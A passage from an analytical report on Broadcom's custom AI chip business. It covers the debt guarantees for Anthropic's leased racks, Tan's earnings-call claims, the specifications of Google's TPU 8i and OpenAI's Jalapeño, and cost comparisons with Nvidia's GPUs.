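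This deal uses a separate vehicle, and Apollo is not a lead lender, but the basic arrangement is the same. The vehicle borrows money to buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment, then leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees an amount equal to the first-lien debt, the loans with first claim on the equipment.

| | June deal | October deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $35 billion | $63 billion |
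| Lead lenders | Apollo, Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley, Blackstone |
| Broadcom's maximum exposure | $29 billion | about $43 billion |
| Debt without a guarantee | $4.5 billion | about $18 billion to $21 billion |

The last figure is a range because the amounts reported in the press for the October deal do not sum to its total. 董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, relays Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reports of about $42 billion in senior loans and $18 billion in riskier debt, which leaves $3 billion of the $63 billion total unexplained.

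According to the same article, the new guarantee requires Broadcom to make up the difference between 72.5 percent of the unpaid rent and the value of the racks if Anthropic defaults. For example, with $40 billion of rent unpaid, the guaranteed amount would be $29 billion. If the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion.

The deal nearly fell through because some of the banks thought the terms did not pay them enough for the risk. Tan spent a weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. This is evidence about whether the guarantees are as "low risk" as Thuener thinks, because the banks had studied the deal closely and wanted more protection before they would lend.

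The lenders' announcement does not give the number of gigawatts that the $63 billion will finance. At the June deal's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for 1.8 gigawatts. If it paid for all 5 gigawatts that Tan expects Anthropic to deploy in 2027, the price would be $12.6 billion per gigawatt, close to the $11.5 billion implied by Broadcom's revenue forecast. The smaller capacity is more likely, because the lenders describe the deal as only part of Anthropic's supply agreement, and the cost of equipping a gigawatt is unlikely to have fallen by almost two-thirds.

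On that reading, the two deals pay for roughly 3 of the 16 gigawatts Tan has described for Anthropic from 2026 to 2028. Financing for OpenAI's chip may come next. In October, Scott (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that Broadcom was trying to arrange more than $50 billion for the chip, which the two companies are developing together.

### How large the guarantees could become

If Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion for each of the platform's 20 gigawatts, its exposure would reach $580 billion. That would be almost six times its shareholders' equity (assets minus liabilities), which was $99.7 billion on August 2.

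That is an upper bound, and the real figure should be much lower. The exposures would not all peak at once, because Anthropic will have paid off part of the 2026 equipment by the time the last racks arrive in 2028. Some later deals may also need smaller guarantees. In June, Broadcom's maximum exposure was 83 percent of the money raised, and in October it was 68 percent. Applying the October share to 20 gigawatts at $35 billion per gigawatt gives about $480 billion, still far more than Broadcom could pay.

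The two existing guarantees total $72 billion, equal to 72 percent of shareholders' equity or about 16 months of free cash flow at the August quarter's pace. Broadcom would owe that much only if Anthropic defaulted when both exposures were at their highest and the racks were worthless. If the racks covered half of the guaranteed amount, the loss would be $36 billion, or less than nine months of net income at the latest quarter's rate. Broadcom could survive that loss, but it is too large to fit Thuener's description of the guarantee on the call as "modest."

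Thuener said the risk was low because the labs are becoming more profitable and the chips will keep their value. But both could stop being true at the same time. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell or a rival's models became much cheaper to run, and in either case used accelerators would probably lose value too. TPUs also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's GPUs. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would be paying out on its guarantees just as it lost orders from its largest XPU customer.

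In addition to the guarantees, Broadcom is exposed to Anthropic through a separate agreement that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with notes that Broadcom holds. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) cites a CNBC report that describes this as borrowing from Broadcom. Thuener's statement that the platform brings in outside lenders "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves" is true of the platform but not of this agreement. The companies have not made clear how far the notes and the guarantees overlap. If the two cover entirely separate payments, Broadcom's maximum exposure to Anthropic is $114 billion, more than its shareholders' equity.

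### Whether Broadcom is paying for its own sales

Critics call these deals circular financing. Broadcom sells the chips, helps the customer finance them and promises to repay most of that money if the customer can't. It can record the revenue when it delivers the racks, but it may not know for up to five years whether it will have to make good on that promise. If cheap, guaranteed credit leads Anthropic to take more chips than it could otherwise afford, some of the demand in Broadcom's forecast depends on Broadcom's own financial backing.

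Tan answered that the labs are good investments held back only by a lack of cash. He compared them to "two geniuses in the middle of outer Mongolia" who need help to go to college, according to StatementDog's transcript. Thuener added that outside investors assess the deals independently and that the platform is for cases "where demand is already locked in".

The point about outside investors has some merit. In June, they put only $4.5 billion into debt that Broadcom did not guarantee. In October, they committed at least $18 billion, half of it from Blackstone. These lenders will lose money if Anthropic fails and the racks sell badly, so they have good reason to check whether Anthropic needs the chips and can pay for them. The senior lenders have much less reason, because they can rely on Broadcom.

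The claim that demand is locked in is weaker. As of May 3, customers of Broadcom's chip and software businesses had firmly committed to $164.6 billion of future purchases, according to its quarterly report. The total includes a long-term contract for custom accelerators that Broadcom signed that quarter. A signed contract shows that a customer wants the chips, but if the customer has to borrow to pay for them, Broadcom also depends on lenders being willing to lend.

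Lenders' willingness to finance the plan may be its tightest limit. Equipping 20 gigawatts at the June price would take about $700 billion. According to Bloomberg figures relayed by 董, AI-related financing worldwide totaled a little over $455 billion in 2026 up to late October, and asset managers were becoming less eager to add more. The banks in the October deal plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds to other investors, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. If the bonds sell easily, the banks will have room to lend again. Otherwise, Broadcom will probably have to offer larger guarantees, or its customers will have to take fewer chips.

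The Wall Street Journal reported that Apollo had still not sold all the debt from the June deal that it had planned to sell, while Apollo said it had.

### Tan's hyperscaler argument

On the September call, Arya questioned how much control the labs have over which chips they use. Some of the companies they rely on for sites and funding have ties to Nvidia, and a funder that prefers other chips might not let the labs use Broadcom's accelerators.

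Tan replied that Anthropic and OpenAI will become "hyperscalers in their own right", like Google, Microsoft or Amazon. He argued that they want their own computing capacity, their own data centers and chips designed for their models, and that they will sell access to their models directly. He accepted that they rely on other companies' clouds for now, but said the change was already happening.

The labs want capacity they control, and Anthropic's five-year chip leases come close to providing it. But Anthropic has promised far more to cloud companies. Its prospectus shows $125.2 billion of planned payments to lease Broadcom's chips, according to 董, compared with minimum commitments of $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

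On chips, Tan's description fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI has its own design, Jalapeño, and can decide how the next generation will work, while Anthropic leases Google's TPUs and doesn't have the same control over their design.

Neither lab is close to owning most of its data centers. Anthropic's first gigawatt of leased racks is going into Fluidstack's sites, and Google is guaranteeing some of the data center rent, according to Particle News. Anthropic's capital spending in its IPO filing was $482 million, compared with $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. OpenAI also rents heavily. In 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity with Oracle.

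Established hyperscalers also rent buildings, so renting does not by itself refute Tan's claim. The main issue for Broadcom is who chooses the equipment. A lab can install whatever chips it likes in a rented building with power, roughly as Anthropic is doing at Fluidstack's sites, but if it rents computing from a cloud company, it has to pick from the chips that company offers.

Tan is right that both labs already sell subscriptions and model access directly to customers. But that has little bearing on Arya's question, because a company can sell its own models while renting every computer it runs them on.

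Arya's objection therefore applies to much of the labs' computing, but not to the racks that Broadcom helps finance. At least $155 billion of Anthropic's cloud commitments will go to Amazon and Microsoft, which choose their own chips. The money from the June and October deals, however, can buy only equipment based on Broadcom's technology. Broadcom has in effect accepted Arya's point that whoever arranges the money can influence the choice of chip, and has secured that influence for itself on these racks.

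This creates a problem for Tan's longer-term argument. If Anthropic and OpenAI do become as strong as the hyperscalers, they will be safer customers for Broadcom, but they will also be able to borrow without its guarantee and will be freer to choose another supplier, as Google has with MediaTek.

### Thirty billion dollars per gigawatt

Tan defended the financing by saying that the labs could earn $30 billion of annual recurring revenue from each gigawatt. If so, they can easily afford the chips. Repaying $35 billion in equal payments over five years, at about 6 percent interest, costs $8.3 billion a year, which would leave plenty of the $30 billion for buildings, electricity and staff.

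OpenAI has not reached that figure. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing in 2025 and annualized revenue of more than $20 billion. That is about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, and chip payments at the June deal's price would use nearly 80 percent of it.

OpenAI's revenue has grown a lot since then. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put it at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. At Tan's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would need only 1.7 gigawatts to earn that much, which is less than it had in 2025. Its revenue per gigawatt must therefore still be below Tan's figure, unless its capacity has shrunk.

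Anthropic is probably closer. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is an annual pace of $68 billion, which would match Tan's figure if Anthropic were running on about 2.3 gigawatts, but the company has not said how much capacity it uses.

Zinner estimates that Anthropic spent about 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. If a gigawatt costs $11 billion a year, including the building and electricity, that implies annual revenue of roughly $20 billion per gigawatt. The $11 billion figure is an assumption, and some of the computing goes into training new models, which earn nothing until Anthropic sells access to them. Still, $20 billion would be enough to pay for the chips.

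It is harder to tell whether the labs can earn as much from each new gigawatt as they add many more. If Anthropic installed all 16 gigawatts in Tan's plan at the June price, its chip payments alone would reach about $133 billion a year, almost twice its current revenue. To earn $30 billion in revenue per gigawatt, it would have to bring in $480 billion a year from those chips.

Even these numbers are hard to rule out, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier. But its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and it went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at its current pace. It can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing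 quickly.

OpenAI's finances give lenders more reason to worry than Anthropic's. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It was spending about $2 for every $1 of revenue, while Anthropic was close to breaking even. Banks demanded better terms before they would lend against Anthropic's leases, so they may well ask Broadcom to guarantee a larger share of any deal for OpenAI.

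## Google's TPU 8i and OpenAI's Jalapeño

Broadcom's fiscal 2027 forecast depends largely on two chips that it had just started shipping when Tan gave the figure in September. Anthropic's planned 5 gigawatts for 2027 use Google's TPU 8i, and OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts use Jalapeño. At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, those plans are worth about $72 billion of the $115 billion, excluding the 8i chips that Google buys for itself.

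The older Ironwood probably brought in most of the XPU revenue in the quarter that ended August 2. The table shows each chip's status as Tan described it, according to StatementDog's transcript.

| Chip | Customer | Quarter to August 2 | Plan for the quarter to November 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | Anthropic, Google | high volume | faster shipments to Anthropic |
| TPU 8i | Google | first production shipments | high volume |
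| Jalapeño | OpenAI | shipped, no quantity given | further shipments |
| MTIA | Meta | none mentioned | production shipments |

Broadcom had begun delivering finished 8i chips to Google, but Tan did not expect large quantities until the fourth quarter. It should become clear on December 9 whether they arrived on time.

### The TPU 8i beside Ironwood

Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026 as two chips, the 8t for training models and the 8i mainly for running them. TSMC makes both on its 3-nanometer process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

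| | Ironwood | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 7.4 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| Memory on the processor itself (SRAM) | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak computing rate | 4.6 petaflops (8-bit) | 10.1 petaflops (4-bit) |
| Links to other chips | 9.6 terabits per second | 19.2 terabits per second |

A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. Most of the 8i figures come from Google's own technical account, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Google Cloud gives the link speed and says it is double the previous generation's. Ironwood's memory size and computing rate are from *Silicon Signal*, an online chip tracker.

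The computing rates overstate the improvement because the 8i's figure is for 4-bit numbers and Ironwood's is for 8-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to multiply. Google says that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the matrix speed of the 8t. If the same is true of the 8i, its 8-bit rate is about 5 petaflops, only a tenth more than Ironwood's.

Google nevertheless claims that the TPU 8i delivers up to 80 percent more inference per dollar than Ironwood, particularly for large models that have to respond quickly. Most of that gain must come from the 4-bit format, the memory and the network.

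Gupta and Mugazambi say the 8i does up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood, but they don't give its wattage. *"Double supplier" strategy formed?* (GMT8 Press, 2026) gives a more exact improvement of 117 percent. The peak computing rate rose by almost the same percentage, so if Google based the ratio on peak rates, the two chips draw about the same power. A gigawatt would then run about as many 8i chips as Ironwoods, and Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would rise with the price of the chip. Tan expects newer chips to draw more power, which would offset some of that increase.

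### Why inference needs memory bandwidth

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from HBM into the processor. The chip also has to read the KV cache, which holds intermediate results from the conversation so far.

A hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters of 4 bits each would fill 150 GB. An 8i needs at least 17 milliseconds to read that much data, so a single user could get at most about 57 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, would take only 0.06 milliseconds, so the processor would spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for memory.

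Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each user has a separate KV cache. If each cache is 1 GB, 100 users bring the total to 250 GB, which the 8i can read in 29 milliseconds. Each user then gets about 34 tokens per second, and the chip produces about 3,400 per second in total.

After loading the model, Ironwood has memory left for only 42 of these users and would produce about 1,600 tokens per second in total. The 8i would produce more than twice as many tokens per second with only 16 percent more bandwidth, because its larger memory lets more users share each read of the parameters.

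This also explains why Google put more memory on the 8i than on the 8t. The 8i has eight stacks of HBM and the 8t has six, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The 8t calculates faster, at 12.6 petaflops, but the 8i has about 64 percent more memory bandwidth per petaflop.

The largest models need many chips, which have to exchange results for every token. Many of these models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few specialized parts of the model. Those parts may be on any chip in the group, so a slow route between two distant chips delays the answer.

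Ironwood's network is a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a group of 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16, data may need up to 16 hops to get from one chip to another. Google's new arrangement for the 8i, Boardfly, adds more direct links between distant chips and cuts the maximum to seven. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group, and 36 groups make a pod of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active.

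Google also added a circuit that combines results from different parts of the chip, which it says cuts the delay in that step to a fifth. The extra SRAM also helps because a processor can read it much faster than HBM. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains that the company chose the amount to suit the KV caches of reasoning models. Each chip has only 384 MB, but 1,024 chips have 393 GB in total.

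### How Google divided the work

Broadcom supplies the 8i, and MediaTek helps make the 8t. Google's technical account doesn't mention either company, and press reports have contradicted each other. Before the launch, Mujtaba's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* assigned the training chip to Broadcom and the inference chip to MediaTek. The code names are also inconsistent. "Zebrafish" refers to the 8i in StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* but to the 8t in Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026).

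Tan confirmed on the September call that Broadcom was shipping the 8i, and he referred to "the MediaTek version v8t". According to NetEase Tech's *郭明錤：谷歌将明年博通设计TPU出货量下调20%，计划增加联发科份额* (2026), the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo also describes the 8i as Broadcom-designed in a November survey, which reports that Google cut its 2027 order for the chip.

MediaTek contributes less to the 8t than Broadcom does to the 8i. According to Counterpoint, Google designs the 8t's compute die, which does the calculations, and MediaTek provides the I/O die, which moves data on and off the chip. Google also buys the HBM for the 8t, while Broadcom buys the memory for the 8i and sells Google the complete package.

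Counterpoint thinks memory is the main reason for the change, because it estimates that Broadcom adds 15 to 20 percent to the price of HBM. On $20 of memory, Broadcom would make a profit of $3 to $4, or a gross margin of 13 to 17 percent. It would lose that profit on any chip for which Google buys the HBM itself.

### Tan's claim to have shipped first

Tan told analysts that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of the 8t, "which in fact was initiated earlier". He used this to argue that complex accelerators are hard for a newcomer to develop.

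MediaTek's dates support the first part. Its chief executive, Rick Tsai, said on October 30 that its first data center AI accelerator had begun shipping in September, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026). That chip is almost certainly the 8t, which Counterpoint had expected to enter production in late 2026. Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i by August 2, at least four weeks earlier.

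Only Tan has said that work on the 8t started first. Even if he is right, the comparison is not a fair test of the two suppliers. The chips are different, and Google could have caused any delay because it designs the 8t's compute die.

Tsai's October remarks are the closest MediaTek has come to replying. He did not dispute Tan's account, and he forecast revenue from the program of $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 and about $16 billion in 2027. Those are large sums for a company whose total third-quarter revenue was $5.17 billion, according to *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%* (Liu, 2026).

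Tsai also said that $16 billion would be roughly 20 percent of the market for custom AI accelerators, which implies a total of about $80 billion. Broadcom's forecast implies about $80 billion of accelerators from Broadcom alone in fiscal 2027, which would leave nothing for MediaTek and other suppliers. The two companies may be measuring different things. MediaTek could be leaving out the HBM, which Google buys directly for the 8t, whereas Broadcom's revenue includes it. If they are measuring the same thing, MediaTek expects a much smaller market than Broadcom does.

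### How OpenAI designed Jalapeño

OpenAI designed Jalapeño specifically to run large language models. According to its June announcement of the chip (OpenAI, 2026), Broadcom supplied the networking and turned the design into a chip that TSMC could manufacture, while Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI presented the details in late August at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers.

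Jalapeño's compute die uses N3P, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and a smaller I/O die uses the related N3E, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) lists 216 GB of memory, 15.4 TB per second of memory bandwidth and a peak of 13.4 petaflops with 4-bit numbers.

Jalapeño therefore has a quarter less memory than the 8i but 79 percent more memory bandwidth. It uses HBM4, a newer generation of memory than the 8i's HBM3E. Each of its six stacks delivers about 2.4 times as much data per second as each of the 8i's eight. Samsung reportedly supplies the HBM4 stacks, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026).

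With the imaginary 150 GB model, that bandwidth would raise the limit for a single user from 57 to about 103 tokens per second. Real systems fall well short of such limits, as OpenAI acknowledged in its presentation, because processors also wait for data to move within and between chips.

OpenAI tried to shorten those waits by giving each group of processor cores its own nearby slice of HBM, which holds the parameters and KV cache that the group needs. A separate network carries data between groups. The drawback, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, is that the hardware has to predict which data a core will need and fetch it in advance. OpenAI uses its coding tool, Codex, to find ways of arranging the work that make those predictions succeed.

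Some operators use separate chips for reading a prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and for writing the answer, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. OpenAI does both on the same chip and switches off the parts it doesn't need at each stage. It argues that the balance between the two kinds of work keeps changing, so some specialized chips would often sit idle.

A Jalapeño rack holds 128 chips, and up to 16 racks can work together as a system of 2,048 chips. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches connect the chips within and between racks, so Broadcom also earns networking revenue on each rack.

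OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) rates the chip at 700 watts. In testing, the chip drew no more than 550 watts in sustained use and did more work per watt than Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs.

OpenAI intends to use Jalapeño for ChatGPT, Codex and the service that lets other companies use its models. It did not design the chip for training. Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware program, said the company needs so many of the chips that it can't imagine selling any, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

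Jalapeño can run other companies' models. OpenAI tested it with one of its own models and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. This matters to lenders because chips that could run only one company's models would be worth very little if that company stopped paying. A new owner would still need to use OpenAI's software or write its own.

### What Broadcom had shipped to OpenAI

The Jalapeño chips that Broadcom shipped in the quarter to August 2 were almost certainly samples for testing. OpenAI had only engineering samples when Shan and colleagues visited its laboratories and published their account on August 25. In its own results, published the same day, OpenAI said that production qualification, the testing before mass manufacture, was still under way.

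OpenAI ran its tests on the first version of the silicon, A0. A revised version, B0, was still in the factory at the time, so the chips Broadcom had already delivered can't have included it. Shan and colleagues expect B0 to do about 25 percent more work per watt, and the 13.4-petaflop figure is for B0.

Tan's remark that Jalapeño "shipped" was therefore true but easy to misread. In June he had said the chip would enter volume production at the end of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *陳福陽點評聯發科、Marvell對博通競合角色 確認OpenAI合作晶片2026年底量產* (2026). OpenAI planned to start using it in its data centers by the end of the year, at first in only a limited number of systems.

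The schedule for 2027 is more important for the forecast. Shan and colleagues report that production will increase gradually over the year, with most of the output near the end. A rack of 128 chips and the rack of ordinary processors that controls it together draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. OpenAI would need about a million chips to use 1.3 gigawatts, before allowing for cooling. Its next goal after the first deployment was 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 chips.

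If most of those million chips leave the factory in late 2027, OpenAI will struggle to have them all running that year. Broadcom's fiscal 2027 ends even earlier, at the end of October. If half of the chips came after that, about $7.5 billion of OpenAI's roughly $15 billion would move into fiscal 2028, or 6.5 percent of the forecast. Tan did not mention the late schedule when he said that Jalapeño was "on track".

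Based on the power figures, a gigawatt would run 800,000 Jalapeño chips. Tan's lower price of $11.5 billion per gigawatt would therefore mean about $14,400 for each chip and its share of the networking, and his higher price of $20 billion would mean $25,000. Broadcom has not published the per-chip price, but a reliable estimate would show which of Tan's two prices is closer to OpenAI's.

### The next chips

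Bloomberg reported in August that OpenAI's second chip could reach tape-out within months, according to TrendForce, and in September the chip was approaching that stage. OpenAI wants the second chip to do more work per watt and the third, also in development, to give fast responses at a lower cost.

The second chip might take about as long as Jalapeño. OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. That period starts when engineers began writing the detailed logic; Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. Tape-out was in November 2025, and most of the production is due about two years later.

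If the second chip tapes out around the end of 2026 and follows the same schedule, most of its production will come near the end of 2028, after Broadcom's fiscal year ends. Jalapeño would then have to provide most of the more than 5 gigawatts that Tan expects OpenAI to deploy that year. OpenAI may move faster the second time because it already has working software and racks.

Meta's chips are due in much quicker succession. Broadcom plans to deliver three generations of MTIA between September 2026 and the end of 2027, or about one every five months. With such short production runs, Broadcom and Meta would have to spread the cost of each design over fewer chips.

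Tan expects sales to Google in 2028 and 2029 to come from later TPUs that Google and Broadcom are already developing. Google has also added the 8i Max, a larger version of the current 8i with twice the computing rate, SRAM and memory bandwidth, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. The 5 gigawatts Tan cited for Anthropic in 2027 are for the ordinary 8i, so Broadcom most needs to deliver that chip on time.

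## Custom chips compared with Nvidia's GPUs

On the September call, Tan said Broadcom's custom chips match or beat Nvidia's GPUs and cost half as much or less. OpenAI has published good evidence that Jalapeño does more work per watt than the GPUs Nvidia was selling when Tan spoke. The evidence on cost and on Google's TPU 8i is much weaker.

Those GPUs belong to the Grace Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and the faster GB300, also called Blackwell Ultra. Their successor, Vera Rubin, was only starting to reach customers.

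| Tan's claim | Evidence | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The TPU 8i matches or beats Vera Rubin | Tan's statement | none named | none given |
| Jalapeño beats Grace Blackwell at inference | OpenAI's tests, partly witnessed by outside analysts | three public models | 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt |
| Jalapeño is comparable to Vera Rubin on OpenAI's workloads | outside analysts' comparison of published figures | public models | ahead per megawatt, level per dollar |
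| An XPU costs half as much as a GPU, or less | Tan's statement | none named | none given |

### The TPU 8i and Vera Rubin

Tan said the 8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses" that of Vera Rubin, according to CRN. He didn't say on which model or by what measure. Google compared the 8i with its own Ironwood when it announced the chip's gains.

His claim does not match the peak figures for individual chips. A Rubin GPU contains two compute dies, each capable of 17.5 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, according to Shan and colleagues. Together, the dies reach 35 petaflops, about 3.5 times the 8i's peak. At the memory speed they report, a Rubin GPU can read close to 20 TB per second, compared with 8.6 TB per second for the 8i.

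A smaller chip can still be the better buy if it uses less power or costs less. A Rubin GPU draws between 1,800 and 2,300 watts, so the 8i would have to draw no more than about 800 to 1,000 watts to match Rubin's memory bandwidth per watt. Google has not published the 8i's wattage. The 8i might also do well on very large models, because Google connects up to 1,024 of the chips in one pod, while a Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs. Tan could be right about some models, but so far his claim is a supplier's description of its own product.

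### Jalapeño and Grace Blackwell

OpenAI tested Jalapeño with InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which also published Shan and colleagues' account. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The table gives OpenAI's results, with Jalapeño's figure first in each pair.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Tokens per second per kilowatt | Seconds to complete a request | Top speed for one user, tokens per second |
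|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 / 1.80 | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 / 5.99 | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 / 5.31 | 694 / 182 |

OpenAI's most dramatic figure is that Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 when running DeepSeek R1 at 169 tokens per second for each user. That is the GB300's top speed, which it reaches only by serving very few people, so the peak ratios of 1.5 to 1.9 are a better guide to ordinary use.

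TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* accuses OpenAI of cherry-picking by comparing work per kilowatt instead of per chip. OpenAI divided each result by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by those ratings shows that the GB300 handles 20 percent more tokens per chip than Jalapeño with DeepSeek R1 and 30 percent more with Kimi. Tan's claim that Jalapeño beats Blackwell Ultra in throughput is therefore true only per kilowatt.

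Power is the more useful basis for comparison for OpenAI, which has more trouble finding electricity than money or floor space, according to Shan and colleagues. But the chips' power ratings leave out the rest of the machine. A rack of 128 Jalapeños, with its host processors, draws roughly as much power as a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs. When these full systems are compared, Jalapeño's advantage falls from 1.7 to about 1.5 times with DeepSeek R1, and from 1.5 to about 1.4 times with Kimi.

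Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory. They confirmed that Jalapeño scored about as well as Nvidia's chips on a set of math problems, so it was not gaining speed by giving worse answers. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the analysts did not see the full set of tests.

They had also not seen results from AgentX, their preferred benchmark, which uses long conversations with many turns. These strain the software that stores and retrieves earlier context, so a system that does well on single requests may do worse on them. OpenAI wants to use Jalapeño for Codex, whose work is much more like AgentX than like single requests. OpenAI says the chip's advantage was even larger on its own latest models but gave no figures.

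### Jalapeño and Vera Rubin

OpenAI's published results compare Jalapeño only with Grace Blackwell, though Tan presented the Vera Rubin comparison as part of what OpenAI had announced the week before.

The closest supporting evidence comes from Shan and colleagues, who compared OpenAI's results for its Jalapeño chip with figures for Vera Rubin that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin and about the same number per dollar.

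Jalapeño achieved this without speculative decoding, which the Vera Rubin system used. In speculative decoding, a quick method predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so the chip reads the model's parameters from memory less often. Shan and colleagues estimate that this makes each token three to five times cheaper. Jalapeño may gain less, because checking the predictions uses spare arithmetic capacity, and Jalapeño has only about half as much arithmetic capacity per unit of memory bandwidth as Rubin.

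The Vera Rubin figures were early too, and Nvidia's software should improve. More importantly, customers can already buy Vera Rubin, while most Jalapeño chips are due near the end of 2027. Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its next generation, Feynman, in 2028, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). Tan's comparison was reasonable for the summer of 2026, but by the time OpenAI has large numbers of Jalapeño chips, Nvidia will probably be selling something faster.

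### Half the cost

When Rasgon contrasted Broadcom's revenue of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt with a competitor's $40 billion, Tan replied, "you made my point exactly" (StatementDog's transcript). The $40 billion matches Nvidia's estimate of its revenue per gigawatt for Vera Rubin. cnyes' *輝達財報炸裂,電話會紀要全文*, a set of notes on Nvidia's August call, gives $25 billion for Grace Blackwell.

The next table shows Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt as a share of Nvidia's. The first row uses Rasgon's result, and the other two use the range Tan gave later in the call.

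| Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt | Share of Grace Blackwell's | Share of Vera Rubin's |
|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | 46% | 29% |
| $20 billion | 80% | 50% |
| $30 billion | 120% | 75% |

Only Rasgon's number supports "less than half", and it may be too low because it is based on customers getting all 30 gigawatts of sites ready on time.

Supplier revenue is also a poor measure of what the customer pays. Nvidia's figure can include central processors and network cards as well as GPUs, whereas a customer that buys only chips from Broadcom must buy more of the machine elsewhere. Anthropic's first gigawatt or so of Ironwood racks needed $35 billion of financing. If that were half the price of Vera Rubin equipment, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin would cost $70 billion, including $30 billion for parts that Nvidia doesn't sell, which seems too much.

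Custom chips are still likely to be cheaper because Broadcom appears to take a smaller margin. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 percent in its latest quarter, while Broadcom's on XPUs is probably nearer 60 percent. If both companies spent $30 making an accelerator, Nvidia would charge $120 and Broadcom $75, or 38 percent less. To do the same work for half the price, the XPU would also have to cost less to make.

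OpenAI has to spend some of that saving on chip designers and software, which Nvidia includes in its price. If such a program cost $1 billion, it would add $1,000 per chip across a million chips, but $10,000 per chip across 100,000. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on custom chips for longer than OpenAI and have struggled to get them into wide use, so a lower price alone doesn't ensure adoption.

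A fair comparison would use the cost per token, with both systems running the same model at the same accuracy and response speed. The cost would include everything in the rack, the building, electricity, interest and engineers, and would account for idle time and resale value.

These shared costs reduce the saving. If a gigawatt of GPU equipment costs $40 billion and lasts five years, and the building and electricity cost $2.7 billion a year, the total is $10.7 billion a year before interest. Halving the equipment price would reduce that total to $6.7 billion, a saving of 37 percent. If the GPUs produced 60 percent more tokens from the same gigawatt, the two systems would cost the same per token.

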